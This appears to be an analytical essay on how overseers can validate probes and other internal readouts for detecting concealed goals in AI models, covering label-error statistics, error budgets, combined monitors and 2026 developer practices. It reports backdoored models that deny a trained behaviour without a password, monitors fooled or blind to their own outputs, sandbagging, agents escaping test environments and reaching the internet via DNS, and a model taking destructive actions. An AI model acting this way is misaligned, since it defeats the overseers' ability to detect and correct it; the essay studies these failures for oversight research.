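If the readout's errors are independent of the label errors, the two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

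d = r(1 − e) + e(1 − r) = r + e − 2re,

and therefore

r = (d − e) / (1 − 2e).

If the readout disagrees with 8% of the labels and 5% of the labels are wrong, then the readout's error rate, r, is 0.03/0.90, or 3.3%. If only 3% of the labels are wrong, r is 5.3%, and if 7% are wrong, it is 1.2%. Near these values, each percentage point of uncertainty in the label error rate creates about one percentage point of uncertainty in r.

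Without independence, the possible range is much wider. Let x be the share of cases where the readout and the label are both wrong. On a yes-or-no question they then agree, so

d = r + e − 2x.

Since x can range from 0 to the smaller of r and e, the readout's error rate can range from |d − e| to d + e. Suppose testers ask 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong labels, and the readout disagrees with 80 labels.

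| How the errors are related | Wrong labels the readout agrees with | Correct labels the readout disagrees with | Readout error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readout is right wherever the label is wrong | 0 | 30 | 3% |
| Independent errors | about 2 | about 32 | 3.3% |
| The readout repeats every label error | 50 | 80 | 13% |

The same test result is therefore consistent with error rates from 3% to 13%. The bottom row describes a human simulator, and any readout trained on labels from the same source could behave the same way.

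A perfect score against these labels can be a warning sign, because 5% of the labels are wrong and a readout that matches them all reproduces those errors. A readout with no errors would differ from 5% of the labels. More generally, if a readout differs from fewer labels than are wrong, it must be reproducing some of the label errors. Overseers who compare readouts only by their agreement with the labels could therefore choose the one that best reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

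Errors in the test labels limit the tolerance that overseers can confirm. If 5% of the labels are wrong and nobody can show that these errors are independent of the readout's errors, the upper end of the range for the readout's error rate is at least 5%, whatever the test result, so the test can't confirm a tolerance of 1%. If the errors are independent, overseers could confirm that tolerance in principle, but they would need to know the label error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

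Small label errors can also make it hard to tell whether a detector meets a strict limit on false alarms. In case A, the staff budget allows a false-alarm rate of 0.11% on honest answers. If 0.74% of the answers labelled honest were really knowing falsehoods, a perfect detector would flag them all and appear to have a false-alarm rate almost seven times the limit.

Testers can reduce label error by dropping the doubtful cases, but, as with abstentions, the error rate then applies only to the remaining cases, which are probably easier. Overseers would need to treat cases like the dropped ones as untested.

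### Estimating errors from agreement alone

Statisticians have ways to estimate error rates without reference labels. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) considered several clinicians who record different answers for the same patients. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view. It then estimates how often each clinician makes each kind of error, and updates the guess by giving more weight to the clinicians who seem more reliable. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Machine learning researchers have since used the method to combine labels from crowd workers, and overseers could apply it to several readouts of the same model.

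A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal error rates. Suppose three readouts answer yes-or-no questions, make independent errors, and are equally likely to err whether the true answer is yes or no. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be their error rates, and let d₁₂ be the share of questions on which readouts 1 and 2 disagree. The formula for d above can then be rewritten as

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2r₁)(1 − 2r₂),

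and the same holds for the other two pairs. Combining the three equations gives

(1 − 2r₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃).

Suppose readouts 1 and 2 disagree on 14% of questions, 1 and 3 on 23%, and 2 and 3 on 26%. The right-hand side is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so 1 − 2r₁ is 0.9 and readout 1 has an error rate of 5%. Readouts 2 and 3 have error rates of 10% and 20%. The square root could also be −0.9, which would mean that readout 1 is wrong 95% of the time. To rule this out, overseers must also assume that the readouts are usually right.

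Two readouts are enough to estimate error rates without the true answers if overseers can apply both to two groups. Hui and Walter (1980) showed this for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. The six unknowns are the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each test and the base rate of the condition in each group. Within a group, the shares of people who test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither must sum to one, so each group provides three independent figures and the two groups together provide six. The method requires the base rates to differ between the groups, each test's error rates to be the same in both groups, and the two tests to err independently among people with the same true condition.

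Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to justify for readouts. If two readouts each have a 5% error rate and err independently, they will agree on a wrong answer in 0.25% of cases. If they always err together, they will agree on a wrong answer in 5% of cases and never disagree, so comparing them would reveal no errors.

A third readout doesn't help if all three are wrong on the same questions. Suppose the readouts in the example are all wrong on 5% of questions, perhaps because people are wrong about those questions and all three readouts learned from human labels. On the other 95%, they make independent errors at the same rates as before. The formula now gives readout 1 an error rate of 4.8%, but its actual error rate is 9.75%. The readouts agree when they make the same error, so shared errors slightly lower the estimate when they should raise it.

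Readouts based on different evidence are less likely to share mistakes. Overseers could combine a probe on activations, repeated neutral questioning and a check of the model's behavior, and make sure no two rely on the same labels. They can also measure how often the readouts fail together on models with a known hidden trait. That would be evidence about those traits, but the readouts might still all miss a kind of concealment that no researcher has produced.

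### What consistency checks can expose

Overseers can also look for contradictions in a single readout's answers. Suppose they test a truth probe on 1,000 statements and their negations, and it gives the same verdict on both members of 60 pairs. At least one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong about the world, so the probe made at least 60 errors in 2,000 verdicts, or 3%. The check sets no upper limit on errors, because the verdicts on the other 940 pairs would be consistent even if they were all wrong.

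A contradiction is less clear evidence about how accurately a readout reports a model's beliefs, because the model might hold inconsistent beliefs, as people do, and a perfect readout would report them. Overseers should still investigate, because they can't rely on either answer until they know whether the readout or the model is at fault.

Passing such a check is weak evidence, since a readout can be consistent without tracking truth or belief. For example, a readout could label a statement true if it had an even number of letters and give its negation the opposite label, and it would be consistent on every pair. Checks that link many statements are harder to pass by accident, but a human simulator could still pass them.

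Consistency across contexts also matters, because labels from neutral questioning assume that a model's beliefs stay the same when the prompt changes. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues test whether beliefs stay consistent as a conversation grows longer in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*. Every option in their multiple-choice questions is correct, so the model's ability to solve the task doesn't affect the result. Overseers could use a similar test to find contexts where a model's answers are unstable, and avoid basing labels on those answers.

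### An error budget

Before the test begins, overseers can set an error budget that divides the total tolerance between these sources of doubt. Let d⁺ be the highest rate of disagreement between the readout and the labels that is consistent with the test results at the chosen confidence level, and let e⁺ be the highest plausible rate of label error. The readout's error rate on the kinds of case in the test is then at most d⁺ + e⁺, whether or not disagreements and label errors are independent.

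The cases in use may also differ from those in the test. As before, let R be the largest ratio by which any kind of case in the test becomes more common in use. Let s be the share of cases in use that are unlike anything in the test, and assume that the readout gets all of them wrong. The readout meets a tolerance T if

R × (d⁺ + e⁺) + s ≤ T.

Suppose overseers can tolerate a 10% error rate on questions about a model's beliefs, and they estimate that R is 1.5 and s is 2%. Subtracting s leaves 8%, and dividing that by R gives 5.3% for disagreement and label error combined. They allow 3.3% for disagreement and 2% for label error. The table compares two possible tests, using upper limits at 95% confidence.

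| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the labels | 80 of 1,000 | 50 of 2,000 |
| Upper limit on disagreement | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| Wrong labels found in a review | 12 of 400 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Upper limit on label error | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Highest readout error in the test | 14.4% | 4.9% |
| After the change in mix | 21.6% | 7.4% |
| After adding the unfamiliar cases | 23.6% | 9.4% |

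Only the second test supports the claim that the error rate is below 10%. Someone who used only the averages from the first test and assumed independent errors would estimate a readout error of 5.3%. The same two adjustments would raise this to just under 10%, so the readout would appear to pass.

Both upper limits will hold in at least 90% of such tests, so overseers who want 95% confidence overall would need slightly stricter limits. The reviewers who check the labels also have to use better evidence than the original labels were based on, such as training records or the model's behaviour in other contexts. If they relied on the same evidence, they would repeat many of the same mistakes, and the measured label error would be too low. The values of R and s are judgments, so overseers should publish them with the result.

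Case B needs a much lower error rate, measured per model. The readout may miss at most 1.8% of concealing models. Suppose overseers reserve 0.5 percentage points of this for kinds of concealment that the test doesn't include, and allow for a 1.3-fold change in the mix of the kinds it does include. The miss rate on the test models can then be at most 1%, because 1.3 × 1% + 0.5% = 1.8%. To show this at 95% confidence, the readout would have to catch 299 independent concealing models without a miss.

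Suppose that three of the 299 models labelled as concealing, or 1%, have only learned a reflex and don't believe they are hiding anything. A perfect readout would pass those three as clean, which would be counted as three misses. The upper limit on its miss rate would then be about 2.6%, or 3.9% after the two allowances, so it would fail the test. A readout that flagged all 299 would pass, although three of its flags would be wrong. A perfect readout would have a good chance of passing only if far fewer than one in 300 labels were wrong, and none of the three routes to a belief label has been shown to be that reliable.

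In that situation, overseers should report that the miss rate could be as high as 3.9%, and should not claim that it is below 1.8%. With the readout's 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result would still meet the 0.1% target for someone whose initial estimate of concealment was 2.4% or lower, but not for the overseers in case B, who start at 5%.

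## Using the readout in a decision to release or trust a stronger model

The overseers in case B could not show that their readout misses at most 1.8% of concealing models. This matters much more if the readout raises no flag than if it raises one.

### Why a flag needs less support than a clean result

Suppose the overseers know that their readout flags 5% of honest models, but know only that its recall is between 50% and 100%. As before, they start with a 5% chance that the model is concealing something. The table gives the chance of concealment after each result.

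| Result | If recall is 50% | If recall is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 34% | 51% |
| Clean | 2.7% | 0% |

After a flag, the overseers should investigate whichever recall figure is right. After a clean result, their decision depends entirely on recall, because one figure leaves a 2.7% chance, which is 27 times their target of 0.1%, and the other leaves 0%, which meets it. If they knew nothing about recall, the chance after a clean result could be anywhere from 0% to about 5.2%.

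A flag also gives investigators somewhere to start, such as the question or passage that triggered it. They can then rerun the conversation, inspect logs or question the model in new ways. A clean result gives them no such lead, so if it is wrong, probably nobody will find out until the model causes harm.

However, a flagged model may still be concealing something even if an investigation finds nothing. Suppose a flag has raised the chance of concealment to 51%, and investigators find clear misbehaviour in 80% of the flagged models that are concealing something and never wrongly accuse an honest one. If they find nothing, the chance of concealment is still 17%, more than three times what it was before the readout. For that chance to fall to 0.1%, investigators could miss only about one in 1,000 of the flagged models that are concealing something.

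A flag can have an innocent cause. In a 2024 post on safety cases, Anthropic points out that an internal signal for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" would probably fire when a model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. If the flag disappears when investigators remove such a passage, they have a good reason to discount it.

### What a readout would have to show

Researchers disagree about how much weight a decision can put on internal evidence. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a flag from a model's internals on its own is unlikely to persuade people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. He imagines that a reporter trained to answer honestly predicts that an action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't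 see why, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that the prediction would lead to a strong response, even if theory and experiments supported the method extremely well.

He thinks the evidence must ultimately be behaviour that many people can understand. A readout can help investigators find such behaviour, for example by leading them to an input on which the model does something plainly bad. They would have to show that they hadn't searched too hard, because with enough optimisation almost any model might look misaligned. Internal evidence could also somewhat support one interpretation of a bad action, such as that the model sabotaged research deliberately.

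Greenblatt's argument is about persuasion, so it could hold even for a perfect readout. He accepts that once harmful actions become too subtle for people to understand, models could take them without leaving evidence that convinces anyone. But he also suggests that internal evidence might trigger commitments a developer made in advance. The overseers in case B made such a commitment when they fixed their target before running the readout. His objection therefore seems weaker when applied to withholding a new model than to withdrawing one that people already use.

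The Deception Team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, gives readouts a more central role in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). White-box tools use a model's internals, not just its inputs and outputs. The team worries that a misaligned model could pass alignment tests by deceiving its evaluators. If the tests were otherwise comprehensive, a reliable lie detector would let developers trust the results and correct the failures they found.

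To show the limits of black-box monitoring, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny this unless it received a password. A monitor that questioned the model got only convincing denials. But anyone who read enough of its physics answers could notice the word, so the example is better evidence against relying on questioning than against monitoring outputs at all.

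The team also reports that auditors in its study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) could not identify the underperforming models with black-box methods alone. That doesn't mean probes would succeed. In *Telling FIBS*, both the probe and direct questioning largely failed on the model trained to underperform in mathematics.

FAR.AI's team says researchers still need to show that white-box methods do at least as well as black-box ones in typical cases and better under adversarial pressure. Researchers also need to know whether a method trained on one kind of data works on another, a question the team calls under-explored. The team considers lie detection alone a risky basis for deploying an untrusted model.

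Some interpretability researchers no longer hope that studying either a model's internals or its behaviour will provide highly reliable safeguards against much stronger models. They would use a readout as one imperfect signal among several. A readout then only has to add information that the other methods lack, which many existing readouts probably do. That is a good reason to run one, but it doesn't establish how much weight overseers should give a clean result.

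Anthropic's 2024 post is the most specific about what would make a clean result convincing. It sketches hypothetical safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In one of them, the developer finds "features" (directions in the activations that seem to correspond to concepts), selects those related to deception and harmful plans, and monitors them whenever the model runs. The session ends if a high-concern feature activates, and the developer goes back to a weaker model if this happens more than a handful of times.

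The developer also has to show that the model is unlikely to misbehave without being flagged. It tests the method on three model organisms and finds that some of the chosen features fire in every instance of misbehaviour but not in harmless situations. Switching those features off prevents the misbehaviour, so they seem to help cause it. The developer then runs experiments to estimate how much data it must analyse to avoid missing the features behind a rare, planted behaviour. A red team that knows the method but not the specific features tries and fails to build a model that can misbehave undetected.

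The sketch also uses the model's internals to make behavioural tests more informative. The developer strengthens truth-related features so that the model treats as true a statement that it is in unmonitored use, then repeats the test with a statement that it is under evaluation. If the model behaves the same way both times, it is probably not changing its behaviour for testers. But the altered activations may be so unusual that the model detects something odd or stops behaving normally.

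All of these results are imaginary, and Anthropic acknowledges that none of its sketches fully succeeds. Three model organisms would also be far too few for case B, because catching all three would rule out only miss rates above 63% at 95% confidence. The red-team exercise could supply more trials, but it isn't clear what should count as passing. If the red team wins a round and the developer repairs the method, the developer's later wins may show only that the repair works against models like the one the method missed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine the alignment community's safety cases from a safety engineering perspective and find significant limitations.

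### Whether weak signals add up

If no single readout is good enough, overseers could combine several and clear a model only if none of them flags it. Suppose each readout misses 20% of the models that are concealing something. If the readouts' errors are independent, three together miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, which is low enough for case B.

Now suppose that a share s of concealing models escapes every method for the same reason, and that the methods err independently on the rest. If each method has an overall miss rate of m, then k methods together miss

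s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) / (1 − s))^k.

The table uses m = 20%. It also assumes that each method flags 5% of honest models, and that these false alarms are independent.

| Number of methods | Joint miss rate, independent errors | Joint miss rate, 1% escape all | Joint miss rate, 5% escape all | Highest miss rate case B allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
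| 3 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% |

Combining weak methods can catch more concealing models, but not those that every method misses. Five weak methods are enough for case B if 1% of concealing models escape them all, but no number of methods is enough if 5% do. Adding methods also flags more honest models, and five methods would flag 23% of them. Overseers would still have to establish what share of concealing models escape every method, which takes about as many concealing models as testing a single readout.

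There is some evidence of such blind spots. FAR.AI built a model that accurately judges whether almost any transcript is safe, but always passes transcripts in which it helped develop biological weapons. It recognises its own transcripts without a label. An overseer who used two copies of this model as separate monitors would still miss the cases that matter most. In *Telling FIBS*, the probe and self-report both failed on the mathematics model, which may be another example, although on some other models one method worked much better than the other.

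A real risk assessment faces the same question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Four arguments support the claim:

| Basis for the argument | Conclusion about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
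| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely that it produced such misalignment |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Going from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons. But the assessment of a new model and the good record of earlier models may fail for the same reason. If Anthropic's assessments can't detect some form of concealment, earlier models could also have had it, and their record would be weaker evidence than it seems.

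### How developers used internal evidence in 2026

Developers already use readouts, mostly to find behaviour worth investigating or to interpret behaviour they have already found. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Using readouts this way is close to the supporting role Greenblatt suggests. Anthropic also found that the model did not always state its awareness of being evaluated, which is a good reason to look at more than its written reasoning.

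Anthropic also intervened on Claude Opus 4.7's internal representations before releasing it in April. When it suppressed the model's representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more sharply than in earlier models. Anthropic considered this moderately concerning but still released the model. The concerning evidence was therefore behavioural, although an internal intervention produced it.

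Model behaviour also led Anthropic to raise its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The company attributes the increased uncertainty to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, keeps the estimate at low and refers to the August report for the argument.

OpenAI uses readings of a model's internal activity in day-to-day monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) described activation classifiers that check a model at every token it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The company can call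 for a pause without proof of a violation because a pause is easy to reverse.

OpenAI described a larger system in October. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, its first layer consists of activation probes, which the company has tuned to catch as much as possible even if that means more false alarms. When the probes flag something, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and later layers investigate in more depth. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes catch unknown forms of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, go straight to the reviewer.

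Checking a random sample of unflagged results is a good way to measure misses in actual use. In case A, where a detector misses 10 of the 100 falsehoods among 100,000 answers, a 5% sample of the unflagged answers would contain none of those 10 about 60% of the time. With ten times as many answers, the sample would contain about five of the 100 missed falsehoods, and the overseers could multiply by 20 to estimate the total. This estimate would cover only falsehoods that the reviewer can recognise. Overseers in case B can't use this method because they have one model rather than a large stream of answers.

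OpenAI tested the system by replaying its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the real agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened, and nobody has published an independent check. The replay also tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed. In a real incident in September, the monitors took 15 minutes to detect a model reaching the internet through DNS queries (requests that look up web addresses). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models. It could cite a concrete breach to justify the pause, which fits Greenblatt's view of what a costly step requires.

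OpenAI describes mostly behavioural evidence for decisions about whole models. Its *How we measure alignment* lists fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. The company plans to make the audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning call safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also recommends high-recall monitoring and automatic pauses in the guidelines. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage of development and several layers of protection, to reduce dependence on any one layer.

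### The verdict in case B

The overseers in case B want to rely on a clean result alone. The table compares what they would need with the evidence from the preceding sections.

| Requirement | Present evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The readout flags at most 5% of honest models | Probes have flagged 2–3% of honest denials, but this is not a rate per model | Not shown |
| It misses at most 1.8% of concealing models | The add-on by Shenoy and colleagues missed the hidden behaviour in 6 of 56 models, or 11%, with an interval of 4% to 22% | No |
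| It covers every fact the release depends on | It answers one of the five facts in the example list | No |
| Far fewer than one in 300 test labels are wrong | No way of labelling a model's beliefs has been shown to be this reliable | No |
| It reports what the model believes, even where people would be wrong | Some tests hide information from a human reader, but none covers facts that researchers don't know | Not shown |

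Suppose, optimistically, that a readout misses 11% of concealing models and flags only 5% of honest ones. A clean result would lower the chance of concealment from 5% to 0.6%, or to 1.2% if the true miss rate were 22%. Both are well above the 0.1% target, so the overseers should not release the model based on a clean result. They could do so only if they had put the chance of concealment below about 0.9% before the readout, or 0.4% at the higher miss rate, and had used other methods to settle the facts the readout doesn't cover.

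The overseers may still want to run the readout, because a flag could lead them to a problem they would otherwise miss. They could also choose a more limited release. Suppose they release the model only to vetted users and without permission to deploy code, and this cuts the harm of a mistaken release, relative to the harm of withholding the model, to a tenth of what it was. The target then rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and the highest acceptable miss rate from 1.8% to 18%. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, the readout would have to catch about 15 independent concealing models without a miss, compared with about 165 for the full release. The result from Shenoy and colleagues comes close, with an average miss rate below 18% but an upper limit of 22%.

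This makes a limited release the most promising use of a clean result in the near future. A developer can plausibly build 15 quite different concealing models. But the tenfold reduction in harm is an assumption, and the overseers would need separate evidence that the restrictions achieve it.

### Standards for the four decisions

Release is the most demanding of the four uses of a readout described at the start. The standards below are drawn from the arguments so far and are not the published policy of any developer or regulator.

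| Decision | Accuracy | Coverage | Worst-case evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | A flag makes a problem clearly more likely, and staff can handle the false alarms. The miss rate may be unknown. | Partial coverage is enough if overseers don't treat the rest as clean. | None |
| Accept a single answer | At the working threshold, few enough unflagged answers of that kind are false, given the harm a false one could do. | The readout covers the question, and an abstention leads to another check. | If nobody can check the answer, success on cases where human judges go wrong |
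| Use the readout as a training label | Recall is high before training, and a separate method confirms afterwards that falsehoods have become rarer. | It covers the main kinds of falsehood that training could reward. | Evidence that it still works when training rewards whatever it misses |
| Release a model or give it more authority | The upper limit on the miss rate per model, including label error, meets the target. | The readout or other evidence settles every fact on the list. | Evidence that it reports the model's beliefs and not a human judge's, and stronger grounds still if the harm would be irreversible |

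The standard for training labels is strict because training on a readout can make it less reliable. *Avoiding AI Deception* found that models that still lied after such training almost always went undetected.

Existing readouts can meet the standard for investigations. OpenAI, for example, uses probes as a first screen. Some readouts could probably meet the standard for single answers on subjects where overseers can check a sample. None can yet meet the release standard when the target is as strict as in case B.

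### Moving to a stronger model

A readout that met the release standard for one model would still need new tests for the next. A probe's weights correspond to the activations of the model it was trained on, so overseers have to train a new probe for the stronger model, set a new threshold and measure both error rates again. They can reuse a readout that works by questioning the model without changing it, but the stronger model may answer the same questions differently.

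A good record on earlier models doesn't justify skipping these tests. Suppose a readout missed 1% of concealing models in the previous generation but might fail completely on the new one. To keep the overall miss rate within 1.8%, overseers would have to be about 99.2% sure that the readout still works. If they started by treating every failure rate from one generation to the next as equally likely, they would need 123 successful transitions in a row to become that confident, far more than the number of large language model generations so far.

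Evidence on whether larger models are easier to read is mixed, though they often look easier on simple tests. In *Telling FIBS*, probes did well on politically sensitive questions in every model except the smallest, and Hopkins and colleagues found that a 235-billion-parameter model could sometimes identify lies almost perfectly without special training. However, Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred less well to sycophantic lies in a model trained as a chat assistant than in its base version of the same size. Stronger models usually differ in training as well as size, so a trend across sizes may not continue. *Avoiding AI Deception* found no consistent trend in how often models of different sizes deceived, but this doesn't show how well a readout catches deception.

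These comparisons also use questions whose answers the researchers know, so a readout could improve steadily on every test as models grow and still be a human simulator.

The models that conceal a goal in the new test should be versions of the new model, because a result from its predecessor is weak evidence of how the new one represents a hidden goal. Training several hundred versions of a frontier model would be expensive. Overseers should also recheck the list of facts, because a stronger model may have abilities that add facts to the list. It may also represent some facts that its predecessor didn't, and the readout might then answer questions that it couldn't before.

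Overseers also need to check the test situations. OpenAI warns that a stronger model may easily recognise that an environment is artificial, even if it seemed realistic to the model's predecessor. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always make a model behave better, so overseers can't correct for it by assuming that the model will behave somewhat worse in real use. Measuring a readout on a model that recognises the test may not show how the readout performs in real use.

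Any weaker model that helps with oversight may also fail to keep up with the stronger model. FAR.AI's team trained a model to solve a programming problem by writing code that worked only for the one test case it had seen, and to justify this with a dubious argument. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the monitor, accepted the argument despite instructions to watch for this trick. Anthropic raises a similar problem for its own sketch, in which a weaker, trusted model labels the stronger model's features. If only a model capable of undermining oversight can understand the subtlest features, developers would need a way to trust that model before using it as the labeller.

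Deliberate underperformance is especially hard to handle because a model that hides its abilities can make overseers think the old tests are still adequate. Anthropic suggests running each capability test on models of several sizes and looking for a sudden drop. If progressively larger models scored 40%, 52% and 63%, but the largest scored 45%, overseers would have good reason to investigate. This check doesn't require access to activations, so it can catch some cases that a probe misses. But a largest model that scored 64% when it could have scored 75% would look normal, and so would a series in which every model held back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they did, the smaller models would be a poor guide to what the largest one should score.
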